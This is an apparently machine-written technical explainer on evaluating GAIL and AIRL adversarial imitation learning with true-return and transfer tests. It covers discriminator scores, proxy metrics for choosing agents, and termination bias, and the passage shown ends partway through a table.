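# Checking adversarial imitation learning against true reward and transfer tests

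## What do GAIL and AIRL train, and what would it mean to check them?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person or another program. In reinforcement learning, the better-known alternative, the agent tries things out and a numerical reward scores the results. Reinforcement learning works when somebody can write the reward down. Nobody quite knows how to do that for a task like driving, but demonstrating good driving is easy.

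Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors compound. Adversarial imitation learning lets the agent act in the environment while it learns, and trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other in the same way to produce realistic images.

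Two algorithms dominate the literature on checking the results of adversarial imitation learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) modified it into AIRL. If training goes well, both produce an agent that a discriminator can hardly tell from the expert. Checking whether that agent also performs the task requires a measurement from outside the adversarial training.

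### A maze and its vocabulary

*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a benchmark simple enough to illustrate all the terms needed here. An agent must reach a goal tile on a grid with walls. The state is the agent's position together with the layout of the walls, the start and the goal. The actions are up, down, left and right. The dynamics are the rules, or in general the probabilities, that determine the next state from the current state and action. For example, "up" moves the agent one tile unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays put and loses a time step. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It may be random, so π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a in state s.

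Labyrinth also has a reward. In a five-by-five maze, each step that doesn't reach the goal gives −0.004, and reaching it gives 1 plus an amount that cancels the penalties along the shortest route. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so an agent that takes the shortest route always scores exactly 1. If that route has eight steps, an agent that takes twenty scores about 0.95, and one that takes a hundred without reaching the goal scores −0.4. Many algorithms discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is reduced to a little over a third of its original value.

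The last term is occupancy: how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, written as a probability distribution. In the form that Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) use in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor (1 − γ) makes the numbers add up to 1. (Ho and Ermon leave that factor out, which changes nothing of substance.)

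*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a smaller maze of three states, which can be pictured as a corridor with a first cell, a middle cell and the goal. The expert steps right twice. Ignoring discounting, half of its occupancy is on "right from the first cell" and half on "right from the middle cell". An agent that turns back half the time when it reaches the middle spends, on average, half its steps going right from the first cell, a quarter going left from the middle and a quarter going right from the middle. The expert and the agent both eventually reach the goal, but their occupancies differ.

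Ho and Ermon point out that each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy under fixed dynamics, so an agent that matched the expert's occupancy perfectly would have the expert's policy. In practice, only a handful of recordings of the expert are available. Most of the possible states of a large environment never appear in these recordings, and an agent that matched them exactly could never visit any other state. GAIL therefore compares the agent's data with the expert's through a neural network, which has to generalise between similar states.

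### The GAIL loop

The discriminator outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the state-action pair (s, a) came from the expert. One round of GAIL goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator on a mixture of these recordings and the expert's demonstrations. The loss is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a two-way classifier: minus the average of log D over the expert's pairs, minus the average of log(1 − D) over the agent's. With natural logarithms, an expert pair that gets D = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one that gets D = 0.1 adds 2.3.
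3. Compute a reward for every pair the agent visited from the discriminator's output.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more of that reward, and go back to the start.

Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move in one update, because the estimates behind each update are noisy. Their method also allows a bonus for keeping the policy random, but they switched it off on all but one of their tasks. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a better policy is harder for the discriminator to detect, and a better discriminator leaves less reward for the policy to find. The reward in step 3 therefore changes during training. An action that receives a high reward in an early round may receive much less later, once the agent takes it as often as the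 expert does.

In the corridor, an ideal discriminator facing equal amounts of data from the expert and from the agent that turns back would output 1/2 for "right from the first cell", where the two are equally frequent, and 2/3 for "right from the middle", which the expert does twice as often. For turning back it would output 0, because the expert never does it. There are three common ways of converting such outputs into a reward:

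| Reward | Sign | At D = 1/2 | At D = 2/3 | As D approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | 0.69 | 1.10 | falls to 0 |
| log D | always negative | −0.69 | −0.41 | falls without limit |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 | 0.69 | falls without limit |

All three rise with D, so each is higher for whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. They differ in sign, which matters wherever the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends.

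The papers differ on which reward formula belongs to GAIL. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair did *not* come from the expert, and have the agent minimise log D. In the notation above, that is the reward −log(1 − D), which is why Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) list it as GAIL's in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* But Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe GAIL with the reward log D. The papers agree on the AIRL reward, which is in the last row of the table.

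In theory, the choice of formula also determines which kind of mismatch the agent reduces. Ho and Ermon show that GAIL reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a symmetric measure that is zero only when they are identical. According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, the AIRL reward reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the most weight to places where the agent goes but the expert seldom does.

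### What AIRL adds

GAIL produces a policy. The discriminator has little use after training, because when the imitation is perfect it outputs one half everywhere and so favours no action over any other. A policy is enough for many purposes, but it is tied to the conditions it was trained in. If someone moves a wall in a maze, an agent whose policy learned to go left at the fork will walk into it. A reward for standing on the goal tile would still be valid, and a new agent could learn the new route from it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the "IRL" in AIRL, aims to recover such a reward from demonstrations.

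AIRL runs the same loop as GAIL and changes the inside of the discriminator. Where GAIL has an unrestricted network, AIRL fixes the form

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

with s′ for the next state. The term π(a|s) is not something the discriminator learns: the algorithm looks up how probable the current policy makes the action and fills the value in. The discriminator's only freedom is in f, and f has two parts:

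f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are neural networks, and g is the recovered reward. After training, we can keep g and discard h, the policy and the rest of the discriminator.

The term with h is meant to absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g. Shaping means adding γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged whatever function h is. In the maze, h can learn how promising each tile is, so that the difference rewards the agent for progress. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), which applies AIRL to control, describes g as approximating the reward and h as approximating the value of a state, meaning the return an agent can expect from there on.

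Without the split, one function has to hold both. Fu and colleagues show that an unrestricted f(s, a) then settles on the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with what else the best policy might do in that state. The advantage is a good training signal for the original maze, but it includes preferences such as going left at the fork, which are correct only while the wall stays where it was. If g depends only on the state, it cannot store a preference between actions. Fu and colleagues also test a version in which g depends on the action too, so "AIRL" in a results table can refer to either version, and the choice makes a large difference for transfer.

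Substituting this discriminator into the AIRL reward gives the agent's training reward, f − log π(a|s). The agent receives f plus a bonus for actions that its own policy makes improbable, which keeps it from settling too early on a single route. Only an agent trained afterwards trains on g alone, which is one reason a good result for the original agent is little evidence about g.

This contrast between GAIL and AIRL is still standard. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for instance, describes AIRL as GAIL with a discriminator split into a state-only reward and a shaping term, a design meant to let the reward be reused in a modified environment. But *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) states that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward matches the environment's.

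### Two checks

Since GAIL produces a policy and AIRL a policy and a reward, there are two things to check.

Researchers check the policy by its true return, which they measure by running the trained agent in the environment and adding up the environment's own reward. That reward played no part in training. One episode is not enough, because some starting positions are easier than others and a few may be close to those in the demonstrations. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, found that researchers usually average over 10 or 100 episodes. Orsini and colleagues average over 50, and repeat the measurement ten times during training so that algorithms that learn quickly score higher. Their scores therefore reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the finished agent.

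Raw returns mean little across tasks, so most papers rescale them:

normalised return = (agent − random policy) / (expert − random policy)

Normalised return is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 1 for the expert. If a random policy averaged −0.2 in the maze above, the slow agent with a return of 0.95 would have a normalised return of 0.96. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and a score of 1 means only that the agent matched the expert's return, even if the expert is poor. Gavenski and colleagues give the example of a task in which 100 counts as optimal and the teacher gets 75. An agent that also gets 75 has a perfect score. An agent that gets 150 scores 2, which is a strong performance but also a sign that it did not learn exactly what the teacher did.

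The same survey gives a good reason to measure return rather than how closely the agent follows the expert's path. An agent that follows the path closely but stops just before the goal scores better on distance than one that reaches the goal by another route.

The transfer test checks the recovered reward by freezing it, changing the dynamics, training a new agent on it in the changed environment, and measuring that agent's true return. Fu and colleagues did this with a maze whose wall moved, so that the way round was on the left in training and on the right in the test. They also did it with a simulated four-legged "ant" after disabling and shrinking two of its legs. On both tasks, only the state-only version of AIRL did well. An oracle, which is an agent trained on the true reward in the same changed environment, shows how much return was achievable.

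A transfer test must change the dynamics and keep the task the same. Labyrinth lets an experimenter move the walls, the start or the goal. Moving a wall changes where actions lead but not the task. Moving the goal changes the true reward, so a frozen reward that favors the old goal tile would fail even if it accurately captured what the expert wanted. Running the trained policy in the changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did with GAIL for comparison, is a different experiment. It tests how well the learned behavior transfers and doesn't use a recovered reward.

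Researchers can run either check only because they work with benchmarks. OpenAI Gym, a public collection of environments, defines a true cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) for each of the nine control tasks in Ho and Ermon's experiments. Ho and Ermon trained an expert on that cost by ordinary reinforcement learning, recorded it, and gave the imitator only the recordings. Fu and colleagues did the same and state that they hide the true reward from the learner. *Hybrid-AIRL*, by contrast, adds a term to the discriminator's loss that fits the learned reward to the true rewards along the demonstrations, where these are available. That may well produce better agents, but a high true return then no longer shows what the adversarial game alone could recover.

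This setup is convenient because the expert was trained to maximize the same true reward that the check measures. A human demonstrator may be pursuing something else, even in a simulator that keeps score. In the applications that motivate imitation learning, there is no score to check against, which is why imitation is used.

An experimenter who knows the true return can compare it with the discriminator's score. In the table below, "satisfied" means that this score favours the agent, either because the discriminator fails to separate the agent's data from the expert's or because the agent collects a high reward from the discriminator, though these do not always happen together.

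| Discriminator | True return | Example in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | High | The agent takes the expert's route to the goal, and its steps look like the expert's. |
| Satisfied | Low | The agent paces between tiles that the expert also crossed, collecting −log(1 − D) at each step, and never finishes; Kostrikov and colleagues describe this behaviour. |
| Not satisfied | High | The agent reaches the goal by another route of the same length, and its steps are easy to pick out. |
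| Not satisfied | Low | An untrained agent bumps into walls that the expert never touched. |

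## Can the discriminator's own score tell us how well the agent does?

Adversarial training produces a discriminator that compares the agent with the expert in every round. Its score reliably shows how the agent's true return compares with the expert's only when the imitation is perfect. Otherwise, an agent can fail badly and still get a nearly perfect score, even from a discriminator that makes the best possible use of unlimited data. An experimenter who can't see the hidden reward therefore can't rely on the score to check an imitator.

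### The ideal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator receives equal amounts of data from the expert and the agent, and can output any value for any pair of state and action. Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy and ρ_π for the agent's. Up to a constant factor, each pair then adds

−ρ_E · log D − ρ_π · log(1 − D)

to the cross-entropy loss. Raising D shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D). Solving for D gives

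D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

This formula produced the 1/2 and the 2/3 in the corridor example. If the agent matches the expert, then ρ_E = ρ_π and D is 1/2 everywhere. Conversely, if an ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 on every state-action pair that either of them visits, the two occupancies are identical. The agent's return then equals the expert's under any reward that depends on states and actions, so we don't need to know the expert's reward.

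Away from that point, D depends only on the ratio of the two occupancies. Chirra and colleagues express this using the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π) for an ideal discriminator. During training, ρ_E stays fixed while ρ_π changes, so every score is relative to the current agent. This is why the reward in the GAIL loop drifts.

### The road and the ditch

An expert driver stays on the road at every step. An imitator drives just like the expert except that it spends 1% of its steps in the ditch. The true reward is +1 for each step on the road and −100 for each step in the ditch.

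The ideal discriminator outputs 1 / (1 + 0.99), or about 0.5025, on the road, and 0 in the ditch. As a classifier, it does best by labeling road steps "expert" and ditch steps "agent". This correctly labels all of the expert's steps but only 1% of the agent's, for an overall accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mismatch that GAIL reduces, is about 0.0035 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and its maximum is 0.693. By both measures the imitation is nearly perfect, but the agent's average true reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 per step, compared with the expert's 1.

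The table shows the same agent as it improves. The learned reward here is −log(1 − D), and the discriminator is ideal in every row.

| Agent's time in the ditch | Best possible accuracy | Learned reward for one step on the road | Agent's average learned reward | Agent's average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 | −49.5 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.67 | −9.1 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
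| 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

The learned reward for faultless driving on the road falls as the agent improves, because the agent drives this way more often, which lowers the ratio. Comparing a road step from early in training with one from the end would therefore wrongly suggest that the driving had got worse. The agent's average learned reward does rise, but it is useless for judging how much is still wrong, because the last two rows agree to two decimals even though one of those agents is a failure.

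How large can the gap in true reward be for a given mismatch? The average reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies, or equivalently the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. In the example that share is 0.01, from the ditch to the road. Moving a share of probability can change the average by at most that share times the distance between the best and the worst reward:

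gap in average true reward ≤ (r_max − r_min) · TV

Here the right-hand side is 101 × 0.01 = 1.01, which equals the gap between 1 and −0.01. The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the reward. For discounted returns, both sides grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The accuracy of an ideal discriminator is 1/2 + TV/2, so an experimenter could calculate TV from the accuracy and use it to bound the gap in true reward. But the bound also depends on the range of the true reward, which is unknown in imitation learning. If the reward for the ditch were −1 instead of −100, the same agent would average 0.98 and be a good driver, but the discriminator and its score would be the same. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) gives a looser bound. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(2 · JS), which is 0.083 here, so someone who knew only the divergence and the range could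 not rule out a gap of 8.4.

The discriminator outputs 0 for the ditch, so it correctly identifies the one place where something is wrong. The average hides this, but further training would push the agent back towards the road. The size of that push doesn't depend on the damage, though. The discriminator would also output 0 for a lay-by that the expert happened never to use, so the agent would lose the same learned reward by stopping there as by driving into the ditch.

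### Discriminators that fall short of the ideal

A real discriminator is a network of limited size, so it can't penalise differences it can't represent. For example, suppose the discriminator receives the car's speed and steering angle but not its position. If the agent can drive along the ditch at road speed, the discriminator's accuracy stays at 50% even when the agent never leaves the ditch. A limited discriminator's accuracy is a lower limit on what an ideal one would achieve, so using it in the bound above no longer guarantees anything.

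A discriminator's limited capacity is harmless if the functions it can represent include the true reward. The gap in true return is the difference between the expert's and the agent's average true reward, so if none of those functions has a different average for the expert and the agent, their returns are equal. For example, a discriminator for a driving task doesn't need to represent the car's colour if the true reward doesn't depend on it. But to rely on this, an experimenter has to know what the true reward depends on, which is already a good part of knowing the reward.

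Too much capacity is also a problem. A large network can memorise a handful of demonstrations and classify everything else as the agent's, including new recordings of the expert. It may also rely on features irrelevant to the task. Orsini and colleagues note that a discriminator that overfits or becomes too accurate makes the agent hard to train, so people usually restrict it deliberately. In their experiments, the best version of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, discarded half of the discriminator's inputs and three quarters of its hidden activations. For discriminators with no such restriction inside the network, the best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the agent is good or that the discriminator is restricted, and accuracies from runs with different restrictions are not comparable.

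### Choosing among agents without the true reward

A score is most useful in practice for choosing which trained agent to keep. Algorithms like GAIL have dozens of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as learning rates and network sizes), so users typically train many agents and keep one. They usually choose by true return, but Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that this requires a reward that imitation learning assumes is unavailable. They trained more than 10,000 agents to find out which other ways of choosing would work.

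The study covers nine simulated tasks. In five, a body has to move forward, with bodies ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. In the other four, from the Adroit suite, a robotic hand aligns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or carries an object to a target. The study tests three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method close to GAIL, and PWIL, which has no discriminator and rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrations, as measured by a fixed distance function. For each algorithm and task, the experimenters drew 100 random settings and trained each with five random seeds. They then simulated a user who can try only 25 of the 100 settings. The user draws the 25, picks the trained agent that ranks best by a proxy for true return, and only then learns its true return. The experimenters repeated this a hundred times for each proxy.

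| Proxy | What it measures | How well it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Mean squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the expert's recorded states | Worse than state divergence, though some combinations of algorithm and task still reached 75% of the expert's score or more |
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations | Best for all three algorithms |
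| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's data look to a network trained on the expert's | Good on the locomotion tasks, weaker on the hand tasks |
| Imitation return | The learned reward summed over an episode | Poor for the adversarial method and usually worse than action error; level with action error for PWIL on locomotion; undefined for behavioural cloning, which learns no reward |

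The score produced by adversarial training was among the worst measures for choosing an adversarially trained agent. Hussenot and colleagues explain that the learned reward changes during training, as the road and ditch table suggests, so comparing its values across runs or points in training can be misleading.

The proxy that worked best is the Wasserstein distance between each agent's behaviour and the same fixed demonstrations. It is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. For the imitator in the example, it is 0.01 times the distance from the ditch to the road, so an agent that spends half as much time in the ditch gets half the score, whichever run it comes from. It also reflects how far the agent strays, which total variation distance ignores. If the true reward depends on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance,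 the gap in average reward is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. That condition is plausible for the locomotion tasks, where most of the reward is for forward speed, which is part of the state. It would fail if the ditch began an inch from the road, because the reward would change sharply over a very short distance.

When the simulated user chose both the algorithm and its settings by state divergence, the resulting agents had about the same return as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. But on the hand tasks, each of the three algorithms did much better when the user chose its settings by true return than by any proxy, so published scores overstate what a user without the reward would get. Some agents chosen by true return even did better than the expert they were copying, notably behavioural cloning on the pen task. An algorithm that tries to copy an expert shouldn't surpass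 it, and the paper attributes the extra return to selecting agents by true return.

When the user chose among the three algorithms by action error, the chosen algorithm performed about as well as behavioural cloning, even on tasks where another algorithm was better. Behavioural cloning is trained to reduce that error, so this test favours it. An agent trained to raise a discriminator's score has the same advantage when it is tested on that score.

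They therefore recommend choosing settings by criteria available to a user without the reward, and state divergence is the best of those tested. State divergence is also useful for early stopping, which means keeping a policy from partway through training instead of the last one. Holding some demonstrations back for validation made little difference, so it may be better to train on all of them. They also want papers to report how sensitive an algorithm is to its settings, along with its best score.

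The tasks in this study are all simulated and fully observable, each state is a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, and the demonstrators perform the tasks well. With camera images, measuring the distance between states first requires a learned summary of each image, and the proxy can only be as good as that summary.

A user might instead tune on a similar task whose reward is known and reuse the settings. The adversarial method's settings transferred poorly. Those chosen by true return on the hopper gave a normalised return of 1.19 on the hopper itself, 0.54 on a two-legged walker, 0.12 on a four-legged ant and 0.06 on the humanoid. Settings from other tasks gave at most 0.31 on the humanoid, compared with 1.10 for settings chosen on the humanoid itself. Behavioural cloning lost much less. Its settings from other tasks gave between 0.25 and 0.50 on the humanoid, compared with 0.65 for settings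 chosen there. Tuning on several tasks at once helped, but choosing settings by state divergence on the target task still worked better.

### Scoring the expert with the same discriminator

If the problem with a learned return is that the reward function keeps changing, one remedy is to score the expert with the same version of that function. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, for agents that learn from only one demonstration.

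Unlike GAIL's, their discriminator takes two states and predicts whether the agent could get from the first to the second in a single step. It learns from the agent's own experience, with consecutive states as positive examples and random pairs and pairs in reverse order as negative ones. The agent's reward depends on how many demonstrated states appear to be one step away from the state it has just reached.

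The sum of this reward over an episode was a poor measure of progress. On the hopper, the ant and the two-legged walker, it rose and then fell over three million training steps, while the true return showed no such fall. This was probably because the discriminator improved. As it received more data from near the demonstration, it treated fewer states as reachable, so good behaviour received less reward. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the agent's learned return by the demonstration's, using the same discriminator for both. This ratio followed the true return on all five of their tasks.

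The same division would work in the road and ditch example, which has a GAIL-style discriminator. The expert's average learned reward is the reward for a step on the road, so the ratios for the table's four rows are 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, the share of time the agent spends on the road. Dividing by the expert's score removes the drift, so these ratios, unlike the raw scores, can be compared across training. It doesn't solve the problem of stakes, because 0.99 is still a flattering score for an agent whose true reward averages below zero.

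The experimenters picked a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) by the ratio alone and compared it with the best checkpoint of the same run. Its return was on average 2 to 4% lower, depending on the task. The loss was 13 to 45% for PWIL agents chosen by Wasserstein distance, and 18 to 92% for f-IRL, an adversarial method, when agents were chosen by its own training loss.

This comparison makes the ratio look somewhat better than it is. The experiment used the ratio to choose only among the new algorithm's checkpoints, and the Wasserstein distance only among GAIL's. The new algorithm trained so steadily that almost any late checkpoint would have been a decent choice. The number of demonstrations may explain why the Wasserstein distance did poorly here but well in Hussenot and colleagues' study. Their agents had 11 or 20 demonstrations, while this experiment used one, which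 is a small sample of an expert's distribution. Finally, the new algorithm has a setting that balances its own reward against GAIL's, and the value used for the main results came from a search scored in true return. This probably had little effect, since most values did about equally well.

### What published scores owe to the true reward

The large study by Orsini and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of settings. It ran in two stages. The first, which they call the "wide" experiment, drew 12,083 random settings for each of ten tasks. They then looked at the results, removed the options that were clearly worse, and drew another 25,334 settings per task from what was left. This second stage is the "main" experiment, the basis for most of their conclusions. The final normalised returns on the locomotion tasks were:

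| Task | Wide, 90th percentile | Wide, 95th percentile | Main, 90th percentile | Main, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

On the humanoid, nine out of ten settings in the wide experiment produced an agent that scored 0.06 or less, barely better than acting at random, while the best setting reached 1.02. Someone who reads a paper that reports only the best setting would therefore expect much more from the algorithm than a user who picks a setting blind is likely to get. A user who can measure the true return and tries about 13 random settings has an even chance of finding one at or above the 95th percentile, but on the humanoid the 95th percentile is only 0.30.

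The two columns for the main experiment show much better results because the experimenters had first removed options that did worse on the environment's true reward. These included one of the four reinforcement learning algorithms and one of the four reward formulas. The better numbers therefore describe a user who picks at random from options that were narrowed down using the true reward. This is a normal way for a field to make progress, and the narrower set may well carry over to new tasks. But the true reward, which is supposed to be hidden, has already influenced the choice of settings before the user starts tuning.

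It is doubtful that the advice carries over to human demonstrators. Most of the study's demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, but the door and hammer tasks also had human recordings. Several conclusions changed with the demonstrator. The AIRL reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped with most synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Discriminators also needed to be smaller and more strongly regularised with human data, which suggests that human demonstrations contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise.

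Some of this comes from mismatched episode lengths. The human operators could end an episode when they considered the job done, but the agents had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match was probably impossible. The study suggests that −log(1 − D) works better here because the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a finite penalty for behavior the expert never shows, while the divergence corresponding to the AIRL reward gives an infinite one. With only two human tasks, this explanation is a guess. But a user who tuned everything on synthetic demonstrations and then switched to human ones would have started with the wrong reward formula.

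Selection by true return can also look strange on the human tasks. With the hammer, people averaged a return of 3,071 and the synthetic expert 12,794. The best agent trained on the human recordings in the main experiment had a normalised return of 5.55, or about 18,300, which is six times the human average. This is partly because some of the human demonstrations probably failed, so an agent that copied only the successful ones would easily beat the average. Still, nine in ten settings scored 0.46 or less on the same task. Finding the agent that scored 5.55 required the true reward, and a measure of closeness to the recordings might well have ranked it below others.

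### A search that selected without true return

Chirra and colleagues did large-scale tuning without the true reward, which is rare. They wanted a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, and had a language model write candidates. They started with four known formulas, including those of GAIL and AIRL. In each generation, the language model combined pairs of formulas into new ones, and the researchers trained an agent with each candidate and kept the best. They tried about 200 candidates on a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders.

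"Best" in this search meant the smallest Wasserstein distance between the trained agent's behaviour and the demonstrations. True return didn't enter into the selection. The winning formula, which they call DAIL, is

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the discriminator's estimate of log(ρ_E / ρ_π). It always lies between 0 and 1, and it drops to nearly nothing for steps that look like random behaviour, for which GAIL's formula still pays a noticeable amount. On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas, and the normalised return went up by 12.5%. The true return was a fair test here, since the search hadn't used it. The formula also did well on other games and on most measures for simulated locomotion, none of which had played any part in the search.

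This supports Hussenot and colleagues' case for judging agents by their distance from the demonstrations, but part of the pipeline still depends on the true reward. To compare DAIL with GAIL under five ways of restraining the discriminator, the experimenters took settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had chosen them using the true return. GAIL's average score across three games ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the restraint, and DAIL's from 0.61 to 0.96. DAIL did better under three of the five restraints and GAIL under the other two. A user without the true reward would want to know which restraint to use at least as much as which formula.

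### Errors that matter and errors that don't

All the proxies so far measure how much the agent deviates, but not how serious the consequences are. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) addresses this problem for choosing which checkpoint to run on a robot, when every trial takes a person's time and may break something. Its policies are trained with forms of behavioural cloning rather than adversarial training, so the results apply to GAIL and AIRL only by analogy.

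In one of their experiments, they disturbed the actions of a box-packing policy either slightly at every step or strongly at the few critical moments, such as when the robot aligns the lid. They adjusted the strengths so that the average prediction error rose by the same amount, about 2.5%. The mild disturbance lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the concentrated one lowered it by 40, a difference that the average error did not show.

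RACE, the score they propose, uses successful recordings that the policy didn't train on. At each recorded step, it compares the action the policy would take with the recorded one and gives a mark that depends on how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations. A large difference still gets full marks where the actions vary a lot, as when the arm moves through empty space, but even a small difference lowers the mark where they hardly vary, as when the robot fits one part into another. RACE then multiplies the marks along the recording, so that one serious error reduces the credit for everything after it, on the grounds that a robot that has just dropped the cup will no longer be in the recorded situation. The final score is the average of this running product. In the box experiment, it fell by 1.4% for the mild disturbance and by 53% for the concentrated one.

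In simulation, each training run produced 12 checkpoints, and the experimenters measured the success rate of each over 200 trials. Across eight tasks, the rank correlation between RACE and success was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss (the training loss computed on held-out recordings) and −0.22 for the mean squared action error, which is worse than guessing. The result from 1,800 trials on real robots was in the same direction. But the checkpoint that RACE ranked first was the best one in only 44% of the simulated runs, so RACE is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist.

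In adversarial imitation, the agent acts in its environment throughout training, so its behaviour can be recorded without extra runs, and there is less reason to rely on predicted actions alone. The agent may also have found another good route to the goal, and RACE would penalize each step of that route that departs from the expert's recordings. Weighting a deviation by how consistent the expert is at that point seems easier to transfer than the score itself, and one could build this weighting into a distance between states.

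Variation among successful recordings is only indirect evidence of what the task tolerates. An expert who always drives in the middle of an empty road out of habit produces recordings as consistent as those of one who does so because there is a cliff on both sides. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error, and that it ranks checkpoints without estimating how often any of them succeeds. The quality of the ranking also depends on the score's settings. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with settings adapted to each task and 0.69 with one shared set. A user with no success rates to tune on would probably get a correlation closer to 0.69.

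## When can an agent earn high true reward without having learned from the expert?

We have judged every proxy so far against true return, but a high true return doesn't show that an agent learned anything from the demonstrations. The way an environment ends its episodes can give an agent a good return even if the discriminator has learned nothing. An agent can also match the expert's return while behaving quite differently.

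### What an untrained discriminator pays

In the simulated hopper task, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but stops early if the hopper falls. If an untrained discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action, the reward doesn't depend on the demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent receives 0.693 at each step, for a total of 693 if it stays up for 1,000 steps and about 14 if it falls at step 20, so reinforcement learning teaches it to stay up. With log D, the totals are −693 and about −14, so the agent learns to fall as soon as it can.

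The sign matters because most implementations add nothing to the return after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every later step. An agent that receives 0.693 per step therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode, while one that receives −0.693 has an incentive to end it, whatever the expert did. This incentive is called termination bias.

On the hopper, the push to stay up happens to suit the task, because the true reward includes a point for each step upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a hopper agent with a discriminator fixed at 1/2 and no demonstrations. It reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which used demonstrations. A hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps would also collect about 1,000 points, so the agent may have learned little more than to stand still.

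Normalised return can overstate how much an imitator learned from the expert, because its zero is a policy that acts at random. An agent trained with the discriminator fixed at 1/2 would be a better zero. If that agent scores 0.33 on the usual scale, an imitator that scores 0.60 has closed only 40% of the gap between that agent and the expert.

### Why training the discriminator may not help

The corridor from the first section shows that termination bias can survive training. Under −log(1 − D), the ideal discriminator there paid 0.69 for stepping right from the first cell, 1.10 for stepping from the middle to the goal, and 0 for turning back. With γ = 0.99, three ways of behaving earn:

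| Behaviour | Discounted learned return |
|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal, like the expert | 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78 |
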